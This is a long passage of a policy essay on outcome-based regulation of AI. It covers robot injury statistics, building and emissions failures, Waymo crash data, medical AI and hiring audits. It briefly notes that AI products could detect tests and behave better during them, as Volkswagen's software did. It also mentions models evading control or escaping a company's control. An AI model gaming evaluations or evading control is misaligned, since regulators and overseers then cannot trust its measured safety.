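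The operator also has the best records and the strongest reason to leave injuries out of them. Participants at the 2002 workshop urged regulators to work out who collects the data, how often, and what might tempt them to cheat. Hospital records would give the city a check that doesn't depend on the operator.

### Telling a breach from bad luck

To enforce the limit, the city must distinguish dangerous operators from unlucky ones. An operator whose true rate is one injury per million deliveries has about a 26% chance of causing two or more injuries in its first million. If the city fined every operator with two or more, it would punish many whose true rate was within the limit.

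A fairer city might impose a fine only when an operator at the limit would have had so many injuries less than 5% of the time. It would also want at least an 80% chance of catching an operator at twice the limit. If injuries happen independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution:

probability of *k* injuries = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

Here *m* is the expected number of injuries. Over 10 million deliveries, an operator at the limit expects 10 injuries and has a 4.9% chance of 16 or more. An operator at twice the limit expects 20 and has an 84% chance of 16 or more. The city can therefore set the threshold at 16 injuries, but it must wait for about 10 million deliveries to apply it.

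| True rate per million deliveries (limit: 1) | Deliveries needed to detect the breach | Time at 10,000 deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300,000 | 1 month |
| 2 | 10 million | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 | About 170 million | About 47 years |

The city can detect a gross breach quickly, but the company may close before the city detects a modest one. Detection also takes proportionally longer for rarer harms. If the limit were one death per 100 million deliveries, detecting an operator at twice that rate would take about a billion deliveries, or 274 years at the same pace, and around 20 people would die in the meantime. A clean record is not much more informative, because the operator would need about 3 million deliveries without an injury before the city could be 95% confident that it was within the original limit of one per million.

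Software updates make this harder. If the operator updates its robots every month, 2.7 years of deliveries cover more than 30 versions, and a good average could hide a dangerous new one. The city could pool data from all operators that use the same software, or count more common events, such as near collisions. But counting near collisions would require evidence that they predict injuries, and regulators face the same kind of question about compute and capability.

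### When performance standards succeed

Performance standards work best where the regulator can measure the result directly. A monitor in a factory chimney can record emissions continuously, so the regulator can easily spot a breach and let the company choose the cheapest way to comply. Rare disasters are much harder to regulate this way, because a regulator can't wait to count reactor meltdowns and has to rely on predictions from computer models. One participant in the 2002 workshop feared that this would lead to "legitimate self-delusion", as companies interpreted their own models in ways that made their plans look safe. Catastrophic misuse of AI presents a similar difficulty.

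The workshop also identified cases where a design standard may be better. If failure would be disastrous and engineers already have a method that works, a regulator can require that method. Small firms may also prefer following instructions to paying to work out their own solution. Many regulators therefore mix the two approaches. American rules for passenger trains require parts of each car to be designed to absorb the force of a crash, and also set how much force those parts must absorb in tests. Other rules prescribe a method but let a company use a different one if it can show equally good results.

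In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) examined building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power, and found that regimes of this kind can leave gaps in who is accountable for a failure. These gaps undermine the regimes' performance and make subtle forms of regulatory capture possible. Regulators also need enough expertise to judge methods they haven't seen before. This problem arises in Schuett and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI, which would begin with broad principles because developers know more than the regulator about which safety practices work. But they also want the government to build its own expertise urgently, and they expect the rules to become more specific over time.

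There is little evidence that performance standards work better than other rules. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world, but found no systematic study comparing them with design standards. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still described the case for them as largely theoretical. Much of what regulators know comes from individual cases, including two expensive failures.

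### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. Builders had complained for years about the old system, which involved 19 government departments and more than 30 Acts. Under the new code, builders could follow an officially approved method or propose an "alternative solution". The local council or a competing private certifier had to be satisfied "on reasonable grounds" that the alternative would meet the code.

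Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how many New Zealand homes then began to leak and rot. From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular, with balconies, no eaves, and smooth walls of plaster or fibre cement. Many had no gap behind the cladding for water to drain through, and after 1995 builders often used untreated timber for the frame. New Zealand's heavy rain often comes with strong wind, which drove water into the joints, where it stayed and rotted the wood. Estimates of the number of affected homes range from 22,000 to 89,000. For a middle estimate of 42,000 homes, PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost of dealing with the problem at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

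One cause was that the code's clause on outside moisture aimed to protect people from illness or injury and did not mention damage to the house. A separate clause required buildings to be durable, but only so that they would keep meeting the code's other aims. The official inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) concluded that the law had put too little emphasis on a house's basic purpose of providing shelter.

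Nobody was clearly responsible for the result, either. According to Layton, a later government review found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. Hunn and colleagues heard of many developers who had liquidated their companies after finishing a project, leaving buyers with nobody to sue. Councils often paid because they still existed and could raise taxes.

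News of the failures also spread slowly. The rot was hidden inside the walls. Owners feared for the value of their homes and builders feared having to pay for repairs, the NZ Herald reported from the inquiry's main report. The national regulator did not tell the responsible minister about the problem until April 2002, more than nine years after the code took effect. Its chairman later apologised for the delay, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

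It is less certain that the code did more harm than good. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) reports Layton's rough calculation that the net cost, as valued in 1991, was about NZ$1.4 billion. A 1.8% annual gain in building productivity would have offset it. Nobody has shown that the code produced such a gain, but the possibility is a reason not to judge a rule by its worst result. Hunn and colleagues considered the Act fundamentally sound, and most of the people they interviewed did not want the old rules back.

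Zuccollo and Hensen conclude instead that a rule can't last without a plan for large losses that fall on a few people. The owners of rotting houses were numerous and angry enough to make the government act. In 2004 it adopted a new regime that Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes as "still performance-based but more conservative". But *Weathertightness*, a study by New Zealand's building research organisation, BRANZ, cites evidence of leaks in houses less than ten years old despite the later reforms.

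### Volkswagen's emissions tests

New Zealand's building code was loose, and nobody measured whether houses met it. The American limit on nitrogen oxides from cars was precise, and regulators tested cars against it, but Volkswagen still evaded it for seven years.

The Environmental Protection Agency certified cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments around California. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

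The agency had dealt with similar cheating before. Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations* describes a 2017 paper on diesel emissions in which Coglianese and Nash compared the case with a 1990s scandal over truck engines that met the limit in the laboratory but exceeded it while cruising on motorways. Regulators responded with on-road testing for trucks but continued to certify cars in the laboratory.

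Volkswagen had to achieve a good test result, which was only a proxy for clean exhaust on the road. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese warns that letting a company choose its method also lets it look for ways around the rule. He acknowledges that companies can cheat under any kind of regulation. Volkswagen could presumably have fitted a prescribed device and switched that off too. The emissions limit also helped expose the fraud, because outsiders could measure exhaust and compare it with a published number.

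AI products run on software, so a company could easily program one to detect tests and behave better during them. Regulators could guard against this by measuring results in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did, provided the harm is common enough to show up.

### The argument for applying this to AI

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare careful drivers taking large Ford F-150 trucks through a city at 10 miles per hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The trucks are heavier and more powerful, but the Fiats are more dangerous. Frazier and Reddie argue that, similarly, a small model making sensitive decisions may do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory. They add that many of the most pressing problems, including bias and false information, arise in models far below the compute thresholds.

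*How should AI be regulated?* recounts an argument by Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher with stakes in several AI start-ups. The same electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng would regulate those products rather than the motor. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue that safety is not a property of a model. Users can get around a model's refusals, and the refusals may also stop people with good reasons for asking.

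The evidence about changing AI methods strengthens these arguments. Distillation, longer reasoning and better scaffolding can make a product more dangerous without raising its training compute, but a hospital counts broken bones the same way whichever method the developer used. An operator that used Wren, the small distilled model from the earlier comparison, to steer the city's delivery robots would face the same limit as one using Albatross, the start-up's leading model. An operator with a mediocre model could comply by making its robots slower or softer, without improving the model.

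The analogies support outcome rules less than they seem to. Frazier and Reddie observe that drivers of both vehicles must obey the same speed limits and licensing laws, but those rules govern conduct, and a driver can break them without hurting anyone. Governments also require the vehicles themselves to meet safety standards before they can be sold. Frazier and Reddie propose that developers disclose where their training data came from and which uses it suits, so that an industry body or a federal agency can rate each model, much as the video game industry gives age ratings. This is not an outcome rule either, because training data is another proxy, and a model with ideal data can still injure someone. They would also keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny.

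Ng's comparison works best for products with a known maker. A blender manufacturer, for example, can test its blenders and recall them if they prove dangerous. Someone who uses a general-purpose model to build a weapon will not submit the weapon for approval, and whether liability or domain rules can deal with that person is a separate question.

### Whether outcome rules go out of date

Experience suggests that even a rule that names only a result may need revision. American regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines, and manufacturers complied with caps that many adults couldn't open either. Some adults who did get the bottles open left them that way, which exposed children to the medicine again. Regulators took years to write a standard that tested the containers with both children and adults. They also had to rewrite the air bag standard, because its tests used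 dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed could endanger children and smaller adults.

Definitions written by function can also fail. Meyers and colleagues describe two from the same 2002 EU telecommunications directive. The definition of communications networks covered systems that carry signals by electromagnetic means, and it has since accommodated many new technologies. The definition of communications services looked just as neutral, but it covered only services consisting wholly or mainly of carrying signals. Internet calling services such as Skype turned out to fall outside it, although customers used them like a telephone. The distinction caused disputes until a later law removed it.

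An outcome rule for AI would similarly miss harms that nobody listed. A limit on physical injuries would not cover a companion chatbot that deepened a user's depression, and a rule against discrimination would have to choose among several competing measures of it. Still, these definitions should need changing less often than a compute threshold. Doctors will be able to recognise a broken leg however much robots change, whereas the American government had to keep raising its performance limit for exported computers as computers got faster.

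The permitted level is more likely to become outdated. If the city set its limit of one injury per million deliveries to match human couriers, and good robots later injured only one person per 50 million deliveries, a careless operator could be 50 times as dangerous as its rivals without breaking the rule. Tightening the limit would then require new hearings and new evidence about what robots can do, and operators that had built their business on the old limit would oppose the change.

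## Outcome rules in driving, medicine and hiring

Self-driving cars are the closest real counterpart to the delivery robots in the earlier example. They do a job that people already do, on the same streets, and police forces have counted injuries from driving for decades. British law sets a result that self-driving cars must achieve, while American federal regulators mainly collect crash reports.

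### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the minister to set out the principles behind that decision. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer with these vehicles than without them. Neither aim is defined in terms of a vehicle's sensors, software or training compute.

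The law reform commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland had suggested three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident, or a driver who is better than average. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) explains that the first is stricter than the last because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted, or able to drive well but careless.

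The paper proposes ten principles, most of which describe conduct, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to the emergency services. The department assumes, plausibly, that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, but it acknowledges that automated vehicles may bring risks of their own. An examiner who looks for human mistakes could miss one that only an automated vehicle would make. The Act sets an outcome, but officials will decide whether to authorise a vehicle mostly by testing its conduct, which is a proxy for that outcome.

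Some people had asked for a numerical limit instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because British trials are too small to produce enough data, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and crash statistics arrive only after the minister has decided. The shortage of data is a bigger problem for serious injuries than for injuries in general. According to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, human drivers in the American cities where it operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and 0.21 that kill or seriously injure someone. A British pilot that ran 50 cars for 100 miles a day each and had no crashes would need about five months to show with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate was lower than the human one, and nearly eight years to show the same for crashes that kill or seriously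 injure someone.

Outcomes matter more after authorisation, because the minister must report every year on whether the vehicles are achieving the Act's two aims. There is little to report so far. Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that London's first robotaxi service did not use it. The British company Wayve runs the cars with Uber under private hire licences, which require a human driver.

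### Crash reports without mileage

The United States, by contrast, has plenty of crashes to count but no federal limit to compare them with. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

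The order applied to 106 companies in March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The agency expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from automated driving systems, not counting driver-assistance features such as lane keeping. It uses the reports to look for defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must fix such defects through a recall. The order itself does not set a maximum crash rate.

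An outcome rule for driving would be hard to enforce with these crash data, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. A company with 10 crashes in a million miles crashes ten times as often per mile as one with 50 crashes in 50 million miles, but it would look safer if only the crashes were reported.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how much work it takes to get a fair comparison from the reports. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body that American insurers fund. Its researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024, just 22% qualified. Those crashes included 89 from Waymo, 50 from Cruise and 10 from Zoox, but only Waymo had published its mileage,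 so the researchers could not tell how safe the other two were. IIHS concluded that the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human figure of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 at the human rate. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% fewer, about 3 compared with 58 at the human rate. The totals include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

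The human crash rates depend on several choices. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for the places where it operates, then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, because one human crash often involves two cars from the same population. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A regulator who compared Waymo with the first figure would make it look much worse than it is.

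Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes. Some correction is fair, since Waymo must report all of its own crashes. But the estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%, which is still large.

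In a partly independent check, IIHS studied an earlier period in which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The reduction was 68% for all crashes serious enough to report to the police.

The two analyses differ more on individual cities. Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%, compared with 71% in Phoenix. IIHS, which also counted crashes that only damaged property, found reductions of 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', although the sample was small. These differences don't undermine the overall result, but a company with a weaker record might pass a legal test under one method and fail it under the other.

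A limit based on local drivers could also vary widely between cities where robotaxis perform similarly. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, but it estimates the human rate at 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If regulators required robotaxis to have no more than half the local human rate of injury crashes, they would allow more than three times as many per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

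Waymo's figures don't settle whether it meets the British standard, mainly because they compare it with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Under the British department's tenth draft principle, comparisons should use drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. These drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo. That seems unlikely, since even a careful driver can't avoid every crash that someone else causes.

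The data also leave out some conditions. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. None of the cities gets much snow, Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

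### California's freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol car slowing traffic. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in construction zones in May. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

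If California had regulated Waymo only by its injury rate, the DMV would have had no reason to act, because no one was injured in the closure. Waymo's excellent record on city streets was not evidence about its safety on freeways. But a car that drives among road workers is dangerous even if it misses them, and the new incursions suggested that Waymo's earlier fix had failed. The police can likewise stop a person who drives through a closure without hitting anyone.

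The DMV left Waymo free to choose the remedy, but the bar stays until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Because Waymo needs a state permit, the DMV could bar the company from one type of road and let the city service continue. A regulator that could only impose fines after injuries would not have had that option.

### Why a human baseline helps

Driving suits outcome rules largely because people already drive and governments already record the results. A regulator can at least require an automated driver to be no worse than human drivers, without deciding from scratch how many injuries are acceptable. It can measure exposure for both in miles driven. Crashes are also sudden and visible, so there is rarely much doubt about whether one happened.

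The task is also well defined. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that evaluators can test a system built for one task against a clear objective, over a limited range of inputs, and that others can reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has no single objective to test against, and its scores on general benchmarks may be a poor guide to how it performs in a particular job. They therefore recommend regulating uses and impacts, and using technical proxies such as compute sparingly. Medicine and hiring are harder cases for this advice because the results are harder to measure.

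### Medical devices

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company can sell it. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence that gives "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. For most AI devices, the company only has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It may have to show that the software reads scans accurately, but it usually doesn't have to show that patients live longer or recover faster.

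IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, had unusually good evidence. The software examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it. These figures measure diagnosis, which only helps patients who get treated. If 100 people in a clinic have the disease, the software should find about 87 of them, but if only half of those see a specialist, it will help at most 44.

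Many devices reached the market with weaker evidence. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, in which researchers run the software on old records. Such studies can't show how doctors will respond to the software's advice.

Some influential software has also reached hospitals without FDA clearance, including a tool from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, where it missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hospitals had been relying on much better figures from Epic. The harm could have been measured earlier, but no rule required anyone outside the company to measure it before hospitals adopted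 the tool.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Like the federal crash reports, these reports don't record how often people use each device without trouble. The FDA can use them to spot a problem, but not to calculate an injury rate. Injuries are also harder to trace to a device than to a car, because a patient who dies after a missed diagnosis was already ill, and a doctor may have missed the same thing on the same scan.

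A company that makes medical AI can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future software changes and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan mostly governs how the company tests its software, and the FDA still doesn't set a patient outcome that every new version must achieve.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

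Utah is testing AI in a job that normally requires a medical licence. In October 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review, the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews decisions for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

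The stages resemble a learner driver's progress, and they limit the harm from an early fault. But they aren't an outcome rule, since a physician who agrees with a prescription doesn't know whether it will work. The numbers are also too small to reveal rare mistakes. If the system made a serious error once in every 1,000 prescriptions, the first 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none. Even if all 500 were free of serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

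Those numbers may be adequate for acne creams, which seldom cause lasting harm, but they would be much less reassuring for blood thinners or insulin. If Utah wanted to measure outcomes, it could require Nolla to follow up with patients after three months and compare their side effects and recovery with those of similar patients who saw a doctor. This would give the pilot a human baseline, which physician review provides only indirectly.

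### Hiring and New York City's audits

Hiring law had an outcome rule long before employers used AI. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an American employer can be liable if its selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group and isn't justified by the needs of the job, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Under federal guidelines from 1978, if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

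Suppose a screening tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.7, and the employer may have to justify its method. If the tool selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would be lower, 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it above 0.8. As with robot injuries, small employers produce too few results to separate discrimination from chance.

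New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, uses the same ratio differently. An employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law requires this procedure but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 can publish that result and keep using the tool under this law.

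Few employers appear to have followed even the procedure. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted no audit has no such tool, has interpreted the definition narrowly or is ignoring the law.

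The city also had trouble identifying non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. How a company uses AI is therefore no easier to verify than training compute if the regulator relies on companies to identify themselves.

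Federal enforcement of the older outcome rule has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases that rely on unequal results rather than proof of intent. Job applicants can still sue, but a rejected applicant rarely knows how the employer treated other applicants.

### Colorado, Texas and the reach of a "decision"

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of rules for "high-risk" systems across many domains, which make sense for task-specific AI because tools for hiring, lending and housing raise similar concerns about fairness. The law required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. This requirement was partly about outcomes, but a company that completed the required risk programme and impact assessments would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.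 In 2025, legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, and they later replaced it, so there is no record of whether the original version reduced discrimination.

HB 1709, the Texas bill that relied on risk management plans and impact assessments, was broader still. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write these documents for any system whose decisions materially affected access to jobs, banking, insurance, health care, education or transport, or the terms of that access. Legislators considered the bill until March 2025, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report that its basic framework had been proposed in at least a dozen states.

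The word "decision" caused the difficulty because it covered much more than the final choice. Suppose a company of 2,000 people advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, and people who don't see it are less likely to apply. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, the company might have to assess its use of social media. The same could apply if it used a chatbot to draft the job description and the wording differed from what its staff would have written. A court might have rejected these readings as absurd, but companies would have had to decide whether to do the paperwork before any court ruled.

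Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments may be reasonable when a bank or an insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims. They object to applying the same duty to every small step on the way to a decision. They add that users would have to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find hard, and that some companies might avoid AI as a result. Others might have senior managers approve each use, which would discourage staff from experimenting. HB 1709 never passed, so these are predictions, but they give reason to doubt the common assumption that regulating uses is less burdensome than regulating models. The bill could have covered almost any sizeable employer in Texas, far more businesses than the handful of developers a frontier law covers.

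The burden comes from the bill's procedures and the wide range of cases that trigger them, and an outcome rule would avoid much of it. Under a rule about who got hired, the company could advertise wherever it liked and would have to change its approach only if the results were discriminatory. Texas instead enacted a narrower law in June 2025, HB 149, which forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, unequal results alone do not prove that intent. HB 149 therefore regulates conduct and motive rather than outcomes, and it requires much less paperwork.

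General-purpose models make hiring harder to regulate under any of these approaches. An auditor can run a purpose-built screening tool on past applications and calculate selection rates. But if 50 recruiters each ask a chatbot, in their own words, to compare candidates, there is no single tool to audit, and a small change in wording may change the ranking. An outcome rule can still apply because it is based on whom the employer hired. It is then up to the employer to work out whether the chatbot, the recruiters or the job requirements caused a disparity.

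### Britain's reliance on sector regulators

Britain has tried to make this kind of domain regulation its general approach to AI. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance, communications and data protection. They would apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions and get redress. The government did not put the principles into law, partly because it feared rigid rules would hold back innovation.

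The white paper mainly argued that risk depends on context. It said that a chatbot that handles complaints for a clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients, and that a medical regulator is better placed to judge the second. Regulators could also act sooner than Parliament, and companies would deal with officials who already knew their industry. The principles leave regulators to decide the outcomes, so one regulator could take "fairness" to mean equal selection rates and another could take it to mean a transparent process.

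The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, pointed out in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, have no regulator of their own or are only partly covered. British law forbids employers to discriminate, but no regulator inspects hiring the way the medicines regulator reviews devices. The principles would therefore have the least effect where no specialist body existed to apply them.

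Funding was another problem. In 2024 the government offered £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, an amount that the House of Commons science and technology committee called clearly insufficient that May. Regulators would be negotiating with companies that could spend more than that on a single team of engineers. By then the government had also acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose models might not fit within any one regulator's remit.

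The Department for Transport and its agencies already knew how to test drivers and approve vehicles, and they are adapting the driving examiners' assessment framework for self-driving vehicles. But Britain still needed new legislation, the 2024 Act, to create a safety standard, make a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and give officials power to demand data.

As of December 2026, Britain has no general AI statute. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles first. In a speech on 30 November, Burnham focused on keeping humans in control of AI, a goal that no single sector regulator is responsible for.

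### Comparing the domains

Outcome rules are easiest to enforce when the harm is measurable, a baseline exists, a regulator already oversees the activity, and someone is clearly responsible. Driving, medicine and hiring meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Driving | Medicine | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Injuries are easy to count, but deaths are rare | Diagnostic accuracy is easier to measure than patients' health | Selection rates are easy to calculate, but unfairness is disputed |
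| Known baseline | Good for average drivers, poor for careful ones | Available in some trials, but doctors' ordinary error rates are seldom known | Past hiring, which may itself have been discriminatory |
| Existing regulator | Strong, with powers over vehicles and permits | Strong for devices, weaker for other hospital software | Anti-discrimination agencies and courts, with little routine inspection |
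| Responsible party | Usually the company that operates the car | Shared between manufacturer, hospital and doctor | The employer, and possibly the software company |

Hiring has the weakest baseline. A regulator can't simply require AI to match past decisions, because a tool that perfectly copied a biased employer would pass. It also can't easily check whether the tool chose the best candidates, because nobody learns how the rejected ones would have performed. The four-fifths test avoids this problem by comparing groups' selection rates, but a low ratio may have a legitimate explanation, so the law lets employers justify it.

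Responsibility can also be unclear in hiring, because the employer makes the final decision but may have bought its screening software from a company that serves thousands of others. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue such a company as an agent of the employers that used its software. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If software companies are liable, they will have a reason to examine results across all their customers, which no single employer can do.

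Medicine falls between driving and hiring. The FDA has more power before a product goes on sale than either NHTSA or New York City's audit agency, but patients' recovery depends on so many other things that the FDA often has to judge a tool by its accuracy instead. Better follow-up data would help, especially if hospitals recorded how often they used each tool. The FDA could then calculate rates of harm, much as IIHS did once it had Waymo's mileage.

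Even in driving, where all four conditions are largely met, regulators haven't relied on outcomes alone. Britain plans to test how a car behaves before authorising it, and California restricted Waymo because of where its cars had driven. Injury rates are best for judging an established service over many millions of miles. Permits and rules of conduct let a regulator act before anyone is hurt, for example when a car has entered a construction zone.

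## Harms that domain rules may not reach

A regulator of driving, medicine or hiring knows roughly whom it oversees and what can go wrong, but a general-purpose model works across domains. It can draft a hospital's discharge letters, write software for a bank and answer a stranger's questions about viruses, and no sector regulator is responsible for that last use. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) raised this objection to a suggestion from Nvidia, IBM and others that existing regulators should each oversee AI in their own industry. The group accepted that this made sense when nearly every AI system did one narrow job, but argued that general-purpose models bring dangers that cut across industries, including misuse and systems that evade control. It wanted a central regulator whose requirements would increase with a model's capabilities.

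Product rules can also apply too late. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, describes two ways this could happen. A company may lose control of a model that it uses only internally and never turns into a product. Or competition may push a company to release an unsafe model and accept the penalty.

Regulators also improve outcome rules by learning from failures, as New Zealand did when it tightened its building regime after thousands of houses rotted. The owners could rebuild, but regulators can't rely on this approach for irreversible harms, such as deaths from an engineered pandemic.

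### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares lawsuits after harm with safety rules imposed in advance. He names four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Much of the comparison also applies to an outcome rule that regulators enforce with fines, because a fine, like damages, comes after the harm, and the injurer can pay only what it has.

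The four factors lead to different conclusions in two hypothetical cases. In the first, a hospital's software misreads a scan and a patient dies. In the second, a terrorist group uses a model to make a pathogen that kills many thousands of people.

The hospital and its software supplier know the patients, the equipment and the usual mistakes much better than an official could, which favours using liability for the medical error and letting them choose the precautions. AI developers likewise know their models better than any government does, but they know little about how many groups want to make a pathogen. Intelligence agencies are better placed to judge that, though nobody has good figures for the overall risk.

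The injurer's ability to pay separates the cases more sharply. If a firm can lose no more than its assets, then:

expected payment = chance of the accident × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

The following figures are hypothetical.

| | Hospital | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $5 million | $1 trillion |
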